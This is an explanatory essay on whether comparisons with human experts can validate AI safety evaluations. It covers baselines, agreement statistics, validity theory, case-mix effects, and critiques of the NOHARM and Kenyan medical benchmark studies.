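# Whether comparisons with human experts can validate AI safety evaluation results

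## What comparing AI with human experts is meant to show

A safety evaluation is a test that a developer, a government body or an outside researcher runs on an AI system to find out whether it gives harmful answers, takes harmful actions or could help somebody do harm. Many of these tests require judgement because a computer cannot look up the right answer. Evaluators therefore ask physicians, biologists, security engineers and other specialists to decide, for example, whether a reply about chest pain would put a patient at risk or whether a description of a laboratory procedure would help a poisoner. Evaluators then report the results as comparisons, such as that the system did as well as the doctors, or that the grading software agreed with the specialists on nine replies out of ten.

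A comparison with human experts can show that an AI system is safe only if several further assumptions hold. Which assumptions are needed depends first on what the experts were doing in the comparison.

### Four jobs for experts

An expert baseline is the measured performance of experts on the same task that the AI system gets. For example, a group of biologists might answer a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and the evaluator would compare their average score with the model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers with a human baseline to publish the human statistics and any differences between the human and AI tests, such as human scores that cover only questions in each person's own specialty. Other human baselines don't require expertise. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close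 AI comes to general human ability, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Such a sample is a sensible baseline for claims that a system is "human-level", but a poor one for claims that it is as careful as a pharmacist.

Experts can also set the reference standard, the verdict that the evaluator treats as correct. For example, a panel of emergency physicians reads a set of patient descriptions and decides which patients need an ambulance, and the evaluator marks the system's advice against the panel's list. This doesn't measure how well the physicians perform, because their decisions are correct by definition. Medicine, which supplies much of the vocabulary, often has a firmer standard than expert opinion, but AI safety rarely does. The teaching example in *Foundational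 Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) checks a blood-based measure for prostate cancer against biopsies, though even this example has to assume, for simplicity, that the biopsy is always right.

A third job is grading outputs. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two ways of training OpenAI's models to handle risky requests. They drew 2,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use and showed reviewers two competing replies to each. Three to five people judged each pair and rated each reply's safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). OpenAI chose these reviewers for their strong record in knowledge work, not for any background in safety, so this was not strictly expert grading, a detail that second-hand accounts of such studies can easily leave out.

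Finally, experts can label a sample of outputs so that the evaluator can check an automated grader, which is an AI model that decides whether each answer or action breaks the evaluation's stated definition of safe behaviour. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), Said and Sani had an automated grader score 1,440 chatbot replies to harmful requests, and two safety experts labelled 270 of those replies by hand. Close agreement between the experts and the grader is a reason to trust the grader on the 1,170 replies that no expert read, but it doesn't show how the chatbots compare with people. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends running such a check across a range of item difficulties. This is sensible because a grader that catches blatant cases may still miss subtle ones.

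Comparisons made for these different purposes produce figures that look alike. In an invented example, one study reports that "experts scored 85%" and another reports "85% agreement with experts". The first figure measures how often the experts were right. The second measures agreement, which could be this high even if everyone were wrong.

### Reliability and validity

Most evaluation reports use "reliability" loosely, to mean that graders agree with each other. Validity means that a score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

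*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians read the same 20 fetal heart-rate traces and call each one normal or abnormal. They find 6, 6, 9, 7 and 12 abnormal traces, and two of them, A and C, give the same verdict on 17 of the 20. These figures show how the obstetricians' judgments compare, but not how the babies were doing. If all five had learned from the same mistaken textbook, they could agree on every trace and be wrong about many of them.

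Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement, which is how close the assessments are, from reliability, which is how well the assessments tell patients apart. If every trace on a ward is plainly normal, five readers will agree perfectly, but this won't show whether they can spot an abnormal one. Disagreement does bear on validity, because two graders who give opposite verdicts under the same definition cannot both be right, although experts sometimes have good reasons to disagree.

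Measurement theory, the branch of psychology and education research that studies what test scores mean, has a settled though not uncontested way of framing validity. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores and the actions they take because of them, not of the test itself. He counted ratings and judgements as scores, so his argument covers graders as well as exams. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned this into a procedure in which evaluators write out the claim as an argument, with every inference and assumption between the test response and the conclusion, and then ask how plausible each one is. Whether a question set is valid therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A set of questions on hazardous chemistry might give good support to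 "this model knows textbook chemistry" and almost none to "this model could not help anyone make a weapon".

Messick named two general ways an interpretation of a test score can fail, and both occur in AI safety. The test can be too narrow for what it is meant to measure, as when an evaluator asks only single-turn questions in English and then reports on how the system treats its users. Something unrelated can also affect the score. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know, and a model has the same advantage if the test questions were in its training data.

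Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry the argument-based approach over to machine learning. They write it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a list of assumptions and $I$ is the inference that somebody wants to draw. The score alone does not yield $I$. Their procedure has four steps: state the inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and cut the inference back to what the evidence supports. Even the modest step from a benchmark score to performance on new cases of the same sort rests, in their account, on test data that is independent of the model, on cases that are random draws from one population, and on having enough of them. (These conditions are sufficient, and weaker versions sometimes do.) Their own case studies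 are image recognition and the prediction of life outcomes, so applying the scheme to safety is an extension, but nothing in it depends on the subject matter.

A rival view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account, treats validity as a property of the test itself, which is valid if the attribute in question causes its scores to vary. They regard this view as compatible with the argument-based account, since it concerns what measurement is, while the argument-based account concerns what people may conclude from it. The argument-based account is more useful for expert comparisons because people mostly argue over conclusions, and the same results can support a weak conclusion but not a strong one. AI evaluators have been slow to adopt either account. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticizes the field for giving the question limited attention, even though building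 a benchmark involves many high-stakes choices about whom it is for, which tasks represent the concept and how to score them.

### Three claims of rising strength

Three conclusions regularly follow an expert comparison, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the score measures unsafe behaviour, and even this requires someone to have defined "unsafe". In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels: a broad background concept, a precise version of it, the measurement instrument, and the individual measurements. They criticise machine-learning researchers for tending to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. The OpenAI study did write down a precise version. Its policy on illicit behaviour treats a reply as unsafe if it would materially lower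 the barrier to harmful action, for example by giving procedural guidance or troubleshooting help. An automated grader then applied the policy.

OpenAI deliberately withheld the policy from the human reviewers in that study to get a view of safety independent of its own rules. The reviewers used their own sense of which replies risked enabling harm. They rated 90% of the replies from GPT-5 Thinking as safe, against 85% from the older o3, and the automated grader had ranked the two models the same way. This is decent evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence that the grader flags the right replies, partly because the reviewers and the grader applied different definitions of safe, and partly because two graders can reach similar averages while flagging different replies.

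"The system is no worse than experts" is a stronger claim. It requires the score to mean the same thing for the system and the experts, which giving both the same test does not guarantee. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates across AI systems, makes the general point that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, a closed-book exam may test a physician's memory more than the care she takes with patients. The claim also requires a threshold for "no worse". Medical researchers set a non-inferiority margin before the study starts, which is the largest shortfall against experts that they will accept.

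The strongest claim, that the system is safe enough to use, is about a decision. It depends on facts that a comparison with experts doesn't provide, such as how many people will use the system, who checks its work, and how bad the worst failures are. Messick would have counted the consequences of use as part of validity. Critics object that his definition confuses what a score means with what people do with it. Their distinction is useful for safety evaluations because a laboratory can be right that its system matches experts and still be wrong to release it. In tests of dangerous capabilities, matching experts is a reason for alarm, for example when a model plans a cyberattack as well as specialists do.

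### A two-by-two table

Most of the figures in expert comparisons come from one small table. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, and 100 of them are unsafe according to the reference standard. A grader flags 90 of the unsafe outputs and 9 of the 900 safe ones.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Grader does not flag | 10 | 891 | 901 |
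| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs in the set that are truly unsafe (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the grader flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of truly safe outputs that the grader does not flag (891 of 900, or 99%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe (90 of 99, or about 91%).

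A test can have high sensitivity but low specificity and positive predictive value. In the prostate example that Monaghan and colleagues use, the test detected significant cancer in 489 of the 499 men who had it, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it. Its specificity was 16% and its positive predictive value 26%, so judging the test by its sensitivity alone would be badly misleading. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, stresses that sensitivity and specificity describe a test relative to a reference standard. If that standard is a panel's opinion, 90% sensitivity means that the grader caught 90% of what the panel called unsafe.

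Evaluators often boil the table down to a single figure for agreement. The grader and the reference standard agree on 90 + 891 = 981 outputs, or 98.1%. That sounds splendid, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 900 of the 1,000. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised it for comparing observers, and his first example, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, had two clinical psychologists sorting people into diagnostic categories. The formula is

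$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ the proportion to expect by chance. Cohen's version of chance imagines two graders who assign labels at random, each keeping to their own overall rate of flagging. In the invented table the grader flags 9.9% of outputs and the reference standard counts 10% as unsafe, so

$$p_e = 0.099 \times 0.100 + 0.901 \times 0.900 = 0.8208$$

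$$\kappa = \frac{0.981 - 0.8208}{1 - 0.8208} \approx 0.89$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, which is what the grader that never flags would get. Vanbelle and colleagues find κ easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The two verdicts differ on 1.9% of outputs, compared with 17.9% expected by chance, a reduction of roughly nine-tenths. The result depends on how chance is defined. If it means that both graders toss a fair coin, the same table gives 0.96. The result also depends on how common unsafe outputs are, and κ can behave oddly when they are rare.

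Said and Sani's check of their automated grader shows why it is useful to rebuild the table from a published study. The grader matched the experts' labels on 234 of 270 replies, missed 26 that the experts called unsafe and wrongly flagged 10. The paper also reports a precision (another name for positive predictive value) of 94.4%, which fits about 167 correct flags and leaves 67 safe replies correctly unflagged. It gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as the grader missing one violation in ten. But 26 is 9.6% of all 270 replies. Of the roughly 193 replies that the experts called unsafe, the grader missed 13.5%, or about one in seven. The paper also presents its κ of 0.692 as agreement between the two experts, but these counts give the same value for agreement between the grader and the experts. If the figure comes from those counts, the study has no measure of how far its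 experts agreed with each other.

### From "compared with experts" to "safe"

Anyone who concludes from an expert comparison that a system is safe relies on a chain of premises, usually without writing them down. Good evidence for one of them does not make up for a gap in another: ten thousand extra cases will not repair a wrong answer key. A study in which experts only grade can drop the first premise, but it then loses the right to say "as good as experts". Written out in full, the argument runs:

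1. The experts and the system did the same task, under conditions that make their results comparable.
2. The test cases resemble the ones the system will meet in use, in their mix of easy, hard, common and rare.
3. The people who graded the outputs had the relevant expertise, and they agreed well enough for their verdicts to mean something.
4. Their verdicts are close enough to the truth that agreeing with them is evidence of being right.
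5. The grading would have caught unsafe outputs even if such outputs are rare.
6. The test had enough cases to rule out a shortfall against experts larger than the non-inferiority margin.
7. The test measures something at which expert-level performance is reassuring, and not a dangerous capability.
8. A system that is no worse than experts on this test is safe enough for the use its developer has in mind.
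9. Therefore the system is safe enough to use.

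## When an expert's performance is a fair comparison

The first premise in the chain is that the experts and the system worked under comparable conditions. Giving both the same questions isn't enough to establish this. A doctor who has ten minutes and a pen, and doesn't know how her answer will be marked, is working under different conditions from a model that can write a thousand words in seconds, even if both have read the same description of the patient.

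### What defines a baseline

An expert baseline holds only for the people who took the test and the setting in which they took it, so an evaluator who reports one has to state:

- who the experts were, by profession, specialty and experience, and how many took part
- how the evaluator recruited and paid them
- what they knew about each case
- which tools they could use, from textbooks to search engines to AI
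- how long they had
- what instructions they received, word for word
- which rule turned their answers into scores.

A change in any of these can move the baseline even if the experts' skill stays the same. For example, a specialist paid a flat fee per answer has more reason to hurry than one paid by the hour. Time can also differ between groups unintentionally. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which physicians with a chatbot scored significantly higher on hypothetical patient cases than physicians with conventional resources only. The chatbot group also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Two more minutes per case might have raised the other group's scores too, so the trial's human baseline may partly depend on how long those physicians chose to spend.

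A little notation helps to separate the effect of the conditions from the difference between the experts and the model. Let $S(x, c)$ be the average score that $x$ gets under conditions $c$. If a model $m$ works under its own conditions $c_m$, and experts $e$ work under theirs, $c_e$, then

$$S(m, c_m) - S(e, c_e) = [S(m, c_m) - S(m, c_e)] + [S(m, c_e) - S(e, c_e)]$$

The difference between a model's score and the experts' score is what the model gains from its own conditions plus the gap that remains when it works under the experts' conditions. An evaluator who tests each side only once, under its own conditions, can measure the total difference but not the two parts. Some conditions can't be matched, since a model's hand doesn't ache from writing and a doctor can't read at machine speed, but evaluators can match instructions, length limits and reference material.

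### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long distinguished competence, whether someone has an ability, from performance, how well they do on a test of it. Melanie Mitchell gives a classic example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. Jean Piaget saw that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand that hidden things still exist. Many later researchers think the infants do understand, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements. If they are right, Piaget's test measured memory and motor control as well as understanding.

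The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the same distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. Mitchell's group found examples of it in grid puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. AI models did badly when shown the grids as pictures. In some cases, though, they stated the intended rule correctly and then failed to apply it because they got the size of the grid wrong, so their scores understated what they had worked out.

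The error can also go the other way. The group also gave the models the grids as text, with a number for each colour. When a model produced a correct grid this way, it stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. On one puzzle, a model based its rule on the numerical values of the colour codes, which people looking at colours could not have seen, so the change of format had altered the task.

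In comparisons with experts, the human score is often the one that needs this scrutiny. A physician may know that a patient should come back if the fever returns, but not write it down because any colleague would know it too. She then loses a point if the marking scheme gives credit for that advice.

Sometimes the right thing to measure is experts' performance rather than their competence. Patients are helped or harmed by what doctors do, and a doctor who knows about a drug interaction but is too rushed to check for it is no safer than one who never learned about it. If the claim is that a system gives safer advice than patients get now, the fair comparison is with doctors working under ordinary conditions, including time pressure. A claim that the system knows more medicine than doctors do calls for a comparison in which the doctors have time, references and a clear account of what a full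 answer contains. A test under artificial conditions that resemble neither of these is weak evidence for either claim.

### NOHARM and its generalist physicians

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark of medical advice from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, and revised it extensively in July 2026. In these consultations, a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist reads the patient's chart and writes back. The consultations suit a comparison with language models because doctors already do the task in text.

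The researchers started from 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024. Three physicians read a random sample, looking for 10 to 20 detailed and clinically significant cases in each of ten specialties, and picked 149 candidates. They altered incidental details, such as exact ages and laboratory values, so nobody could identify the patients. Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the candidates, and a case could enter the benchmark only if all its reviewers independently approved both the case and its recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty. In 61% of cases, the review led to minor changes in the recommendations or the addition of missing details. The additions make the human baseline fairer, because physicians taking the test can't open the chart that the original specialist had.

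To create the marking scheme, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models to suggest appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case. With the help of two models, a physician condensed the resulting 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 distinct options. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less means the doctor shouldn't. The further the rating is from 5, the more harm a mistake would do.

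An earlier version of the paper included a small human baseline, in which ten board-certified internists worked through 30 of the cases with web search and medical references but no AI. On a safety score, the best model beat the internists by 9.7 percentage points and the internists beat the weakest models by 19.2, though a sample of ten is weak evidence about doctors in general.

The revised version has 101 generalist attending physicians, meaning fully trained doctors who practise independently. Each wrote free-text plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. In this crossover design, every participant works in every condition (or "arm"), so a comparison between arms doesn't depend on which arm got the better doctors. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the arms and adjusted for the order of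 the cases, because something a physician learned in one arm could carry over to the next.

AI assistance significantly improved the physicians' scores, though many of them made little use of it. In the 222 cases where physicians messaged the assistant at all, they sent an average of 1.8 messages. In the transcripts, the assistant often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added everything the assistant recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the assistant's.

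Models working alone made at least one severe error, by the benchmark's definition, in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. LiSA, a clinical search tool sold by AMBOSS, had the lowest rate. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) also reports that LiSA had the highest overall score of any system tested, 86.15%. AMBOSS didn't run the benchmark, but it has an obvious interest in the result.

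Randomization makes the comparison between arms trustworthy, but it does much less for the comparison between physicians and models, because no one can randomly assign a participant to be a physician or a model. When Wu and colleagues compared the physicians with the models, they also grouped the physicians by whether they had used AI, not by arm. The group without AI therefore mixes plans from the conventional arm with plans from physicians who had AI available but didn't use it. The researchers caution that AI use may be correlated with a doctor's skill or a case's difficulty, so differences between these groups don't show what AI caused.

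### Was the test fair to the physicians?

The most obvious objection is that generalists were tested against a standard set by specialists. Every case began as a question that a primary care physician had chosen to refer, so generalists were likely to struggle. Whether this is unfair depends on the claim being made. The generalists' performance is a sensible baseline for a primary care physician who wonders whether a model would do better than her own unaided judgement. But a hospital can't use it to judge whether a model is as safe as its dermatologists, because the specialists supplied the reference standard and never took the test themselves. Wu and colleagues describe the participants as generalists on specialist-level consultations, and warn that the results may not carry over to hospital inpatients or straightforward visits.

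The treatment of unstated actions is a more serious problem. An automated grader matched each plan to the list of options, and the researchers found it very strict: it often scored an action that a plan implied but didn't state as an omission. The scoring rule makes this expensive. The main score is a severity-weighted F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where precision $P$ is, roughly, the weighted share of the recommended actions that the experts rated appropriate, and recall $R$ is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan recommends. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

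In an invented and simplified example, the list for a case has eight appropriate actions. One is a vital test, which has a weight of 24 because omitting it would risk severe harm. Two actions whose omission would risk moderate harm have a weight of 8 each, and five whose omission would risk mild harm have a weight of 1 each, so the total weight is 45. A doctor recommends the test and both of the moderate actions, and nothing inappropriate. Her precision is 1, her recall is 40/45 and her F1 is about 0.94. If one of the moderate actions is telling the patient when to come back, and she doesn't write it down because she does it at every appointment, her recall falls to 32/45 and her F1 to about 0.83, even though the patient gets the same care.

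Wu and colleagues answer that this kind of score measures what would happen if a clinician followed the plan as though it were complete, and that any downward bias would be the same for every system. The claim about bias is reasonable when ranking models against each other, but much less convincing when comparing models with doctors. The grader penalizes omissions, and doctors writing to colleagues leave things out on purpose, while models tend to spell them out.

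Counselling and follow-up raise a similar problem, since many of the omissions were in these areas. The researchers think it plausible that neither generalist physicians nor models treat this kind of advice as part of answering a consultation. Their main safeguard was to give physicians and models the same priming prompt, which explicitly told them to cover it. This strengthens the study by removing the most obvious source of unfairness.

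The same instructions can have different effects, though. General-purpose models needed the prompt to reach their best scores, while many of the specialized medical systems seemed to do better without it, probably because their developers had already tuned them for medical advice. Since the prompt seems to help some models and hinder others, there is no strong reason to assume it is neutral for physicians. The researchers also rescored the models' unprompted answers after excluding categories of action such as counselling. Scoring physicians on the same reduced list would better show how much of their shortfall comes from their views on what belongs in a written reply.

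The list of options may also slightly favour the models, because it grew out of suggestions from language models. A physician gets no credit for a sensible idea that none of the eight models suggested and nobody added later. Wu and colleagues considered a related worry, that the grader and the list might favour general-purpose models. They answer it well, noting that graders from rival companies still gave OpenAI's models the top marks and that several specialist tools beat the general-purpose models. But both replies compare one kind of software with another, so they don't show whether the list suits software better than people.

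These objections make the size of the gap between generalists and the best models hard to interpret, but they give no reason to think that generalists would do as well on a perfectly fair version of the test. NOHARM is good evidence about how complete a written plan is by specialists' standards, and weaker evidence about how much harm the physicians' actual patients would suffer.

### Handwritten answers in Kenya

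The gap was much larger in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), which compared five models with Kenyan clinicians. The study used 507 short clinical scenarios, sampled from thousands that nurses in three counties had written from their own practice. Pairs of family physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, without knowing its source. For alignment with medical guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For avoiding the omission of critical information, the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. The models also did better on both criteria about possible harm. The researchers conclude in their abstract that the models' answers were more accurate, safer and more structured.

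Mwaniki and colleagues describe the clinicians as nurses and clinical officers in their introduction, but according to their methods all 51 were medical graduates, and 27 of them had less than a year of experience. The researchers chose them to reflect the doctors who usually supervise nurses in Kenyan public clinics, so they fairly represent the help a nurse can get today. They are less representative of experts in general, since the family physicians who marked their answers had 10 to 16 years of practice.

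The clinicians wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, away from their clinics, at about 10 to 15 minutes per vignette. They answered more than 5,300 vignettes, including those whose answers were unusable. If each answer was one person's work, that is an average of about 105 vignettes per clinician, or 17 to 26 hours of work. The researchers gave the vignettes to teams, so the work may have been divided differently. Some clinicians' answers probably got shorter towards the end. The researchers don't state in the methods section whether the clinicians could look anything up.

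The clinicians and the models also received different instructions. The researchers asked the clinicians to answer as if advising a front-line nurse, with a short summary, a likely diagnosis where appropriate, and advice on management and investigations. Neither group saw the marking criteria, but the models' prompt told them to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, use local guidelines where appropriate, and suit the advice to a community nurse's practice. Guidelines and local context were two of the eleven criteria. The general framework that the researchers describe for the clinicians has no similar reminder about guidelines, and one of the largest gaps appeared on that criterion.

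Length is the most visible difference. The median clinician answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A longer answer has room for more diagnoses, precautions and steps, and the widest gap was on omissions, as one would expect if length mattered. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that length may have contributed, but point out that raters didn't find noticeably more irrelevant material in the models' answers than in the clinicians'.

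The study provides some evidence against the simplest version of the length explanation. The five models scored close together although the longest answers were nearly three times as long as the shortest, and the model with the longest answers did not score best. So extra words seem to have added little beyond the first few hundred. But no model wrote answers as short as 100 words or close to it, and most of the benefit of length could lie between 100 and 377 words. The researchers' statistical model had no term for length, so it can't separate the two effects. Length and format probably explain a substantial part of the gap on omissions, and an unknown part of the gaps on knowledge and harm.

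The missing quantity is $S(m, c_e)$, the models' score under the clinicians' conditions. The researchers could have approximated it by asking the same models for 100-word answers. Generating all 507 answers cost between $3.86 and $8.68 for each of the three models with itemized costs, so almost all of the expense would have been for the raters' time. NOHARM's researchers tried their models with a 200-word and a 500-word prompt, which is closer to what a fair comparison needs.

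Some features of the Kenyan study worked against the clinicians, but its filtering of answers helped them. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 231 low-quality or incomplete clinician answers and another 15 that didn't fit the nurses' questions. They don't report filtering the models' answers this way. Keeping the bad clinician answers would presumably have widened the gap between the clinicians and the models.

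Authorship was also only weakly concealed, because an experienced rater who sees a 100-word answer beside a 1,000-word one can guess which a doctor wrote by hand, as Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge. The two raters in each pair often disagreed. On the clinicians' answers, their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 depending on the criterion.

The researchers concede in their discussion that they didn't design the two tasks to be equivalent. The clinicians gave practical advice to nurses whose basic competence they could assume, while the models showed the most they could do. The researchers add that a low clinician score may reflect sensible adaptation to scarce resources rather than a lack of skill. This conclusion is much weaker than the one in the abstract, which is the part most people will read.

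### What readers need to know about a baseline

A reader can judge whether a comparison is fair only if the evaluator reports every item in the definition, including routine details. NOHARM's main text gives neither the physicians' pay nor any time limit, so a reader can't tell whether a doctor wrote a short plan because she thought it covered what mattered or because she wanted to finish. Under the STREAM standard, reports of chemical and biological tests should show how the human and AI versions differed. The simplest way to do this, for any test, is to print the two sets of instructions side by side, with the median answer length for each.

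The evaluator should also report how many answers they removed from each side and why, along with the spread of the experts' scores. A model that beats the average physician may still be worse than a third of them, and a design like NOHARM's, in which each physician wrote only two plans in the conventional arm, can't reliably identify the best physicians.

The evaluator should say whether the baseline represents experts' best performance or their typical performance, and should test the system at least once under the same conditions as the experts. If that isn't possible, a list of the conditions that differed, with a guess at whether each one helped the experts or the system, would still be more informative than the two averages.

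## How the choice of cases changes the result

A comparison between experts and a system can mislead even when both work under identical conditions, because the result also depends on the choice of cases. A test set's case mix is its proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases. The second premise in the chain is that this mix resembles the one in actual use.

Evaluators often depart on purpose from the mix of cases seen in practice. Someone who wants to see how a medical chatbot fails will learn more from fifty patients with confusing chest pain than from a thousand with sore throats. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate on the chest pain cases is misleading when someone quotes it as the general failure rate or uses it to rank the system against a doctor.

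### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers have known about this problem in diagnostic tests for decades. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to understand why many tests were introduced with optimism but later proved worthless. They identified two major problems that can make a test look better than it is. Researchers may fail to keep the reading of the test independent of the true diagnosis, or they may try the test on too narrow a range of patients. For example, a blood test that separates people with advanced cancer from healthy students may be no help with the patients a doctor is unsure about.

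*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains where this variation between settings comes from. Many diseases are a matter of degree. In the paper's example, diabetes starts at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, and every glucose measurement has some error. To use invented numbers, an error of 0.3 doesn't change the diagnosis of a patient whose true level is 12, but it can put a patient at 6.9 above the cutoff. Most mistakes therefore happen near the cutoff, and a test's accuracy depends on how many of the patients are close to it.

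They illustrate this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study, researchers try it on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In another, they try it on the general population and find 72% and 92%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection would conclude from the first study that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection, but from the second that it means a 50% chance.

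Real tests can vary as much. The positive likelihood ratio is the rate of positive results among people with a disease divided by the rate among people without it. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a ratio of 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in patients with higher pressure. Applying one group's figure to another is a mistake, but the test really does work better on some patients, so they prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias".

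The same reasoning applies to AI safety wherever unsafe behaviour is a matter of degree. A chatbot that tells every patient with crushing chest pain to go to hospital may be less reliable when a patient reports vague discomfort. An automated grader that catches every explicit recipe for a poison may miss a reply that supplies only the difficult step. In both examples, the measured error rate depends on how many borderline cases the evaluator included.

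### How a ranking can reverse

In an invented example, a model gives unsafe advice in 1% of typical cases and 20% of hard ones, while an expert does so in 3% of typical cases and 10% of hard ones. On a test with 80% hard cases, the model gives unsafe advice more often than the expert (16.2% versus 8.6%), but on a test with 5% hard cases, it does so less often (1.95% versus 3.35%).

| | Unsafe on typical cases | Unsafe on hard cases | Overall, 80% hard | Overall, 5% hard |
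|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1% | 20% | 16.2% | 1.95% |
| Expert | 3% | 10% | 8.6% | 3.35% |

The first evaluator reports that the model is nearly twice as dangerous as the expert, and the second reports that it is clearly safer. Both calculated correctly. If $h$ is the share of hard cases, the model's overall rate is $0.01(1-h) + 0.20h$ and the expert's is $0.03(1-h) + 0.10h$. The two rates are equal when $h = 1/6$, so the expert looks safer when more than about 17% of the cases are hard, and the model looks safer when fewer are.

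The claim that a model is "safer than an expert" therefore means little unless we know which cases it covers. The mix with few hard cases is probably more representative for a model that will answer everything the public asks, but the mix with many hard cases is a better guide if a hospital plans to send the model only the cases its junior doctors couldn't solve. The severity of errors also matters, since an error on a hard case may do far more damage than one on a typical case.

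The simplest remedy is to publish separate failure rates for each kind of case, along with the number of cases of each kind, so that readers can weight the rates by their own mix. *Spectrum bias* (2008), an article for family doctors, similarly recommends that investigators who can't test all the relevant groups state their case mix. If the model does better than the expert on both easy and hard cases, no change in the proportions can reverse the ranking, as long as the model and the expert face the same cases. But separate rates only help if the hard cases in the test resemble the hard cases in use, and the way evaluators find hard cases often prevents this.

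### Choosing cases by who failed them

Evaluators often find hard cases by keeping those that a model has already got wrong. In another invented example, a model and an expert each fail 100 of 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, so the cases the model fails are no harder than average for the expert. An evaluator keeps only those 100 cases. The model fails all of them and the expert fails about 10, so the expert appears ten times as safe, although both failed equally often on the full 1,000.

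Real failures are rarely independent. If the model and the expert tend to struggle with the same cases, the expert will fail on more than 10 of the 100. The gap will then shrink, but it will disappear only if they fail on exactly the same cases. An evaluator who built the test from the expert's failures would get the same distortion, but in the model's favour.

This method also distorts comparisons between an old model and its replacement. Suppose each model fails on 10% of all cases, and their failures are unrelated. The replacement will fail on about 10 of 100 cases that the old model failed, so it appears to eliminate 90% of the failures even though it is no safer overall. Even the old model might do better on a second attempt, since chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. The fair procedure is to use the failures to learn what kind of case is hard, then collect new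 cases of that kind without looking at how either side answers them.

Evaluators can also create the opposite bias by removing cases on which experts disagree, which they may do because these cases have no agreed answer to mark against. If a question has a right answer and two experts give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong, so removing the case also removes an expert's mistake.

Suppose, in a third invented example, that two experts give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 cases, and each is independently wrong on 100. They are both wrong on about 10 cases, and exactly one of them is wrong on about 180. The evaluator drops the 180 disputed cases and keeps 820. Each expert is now wrong on about 10 of the 820, or 1.2%, down from 10%. A model that is independently wrong on 10% of cases is still wrong on about 82 of the 820. In practice, many of the disputed cases would probably be hard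 for the model too, so removing them would make both the experts and the model look safer than they are.

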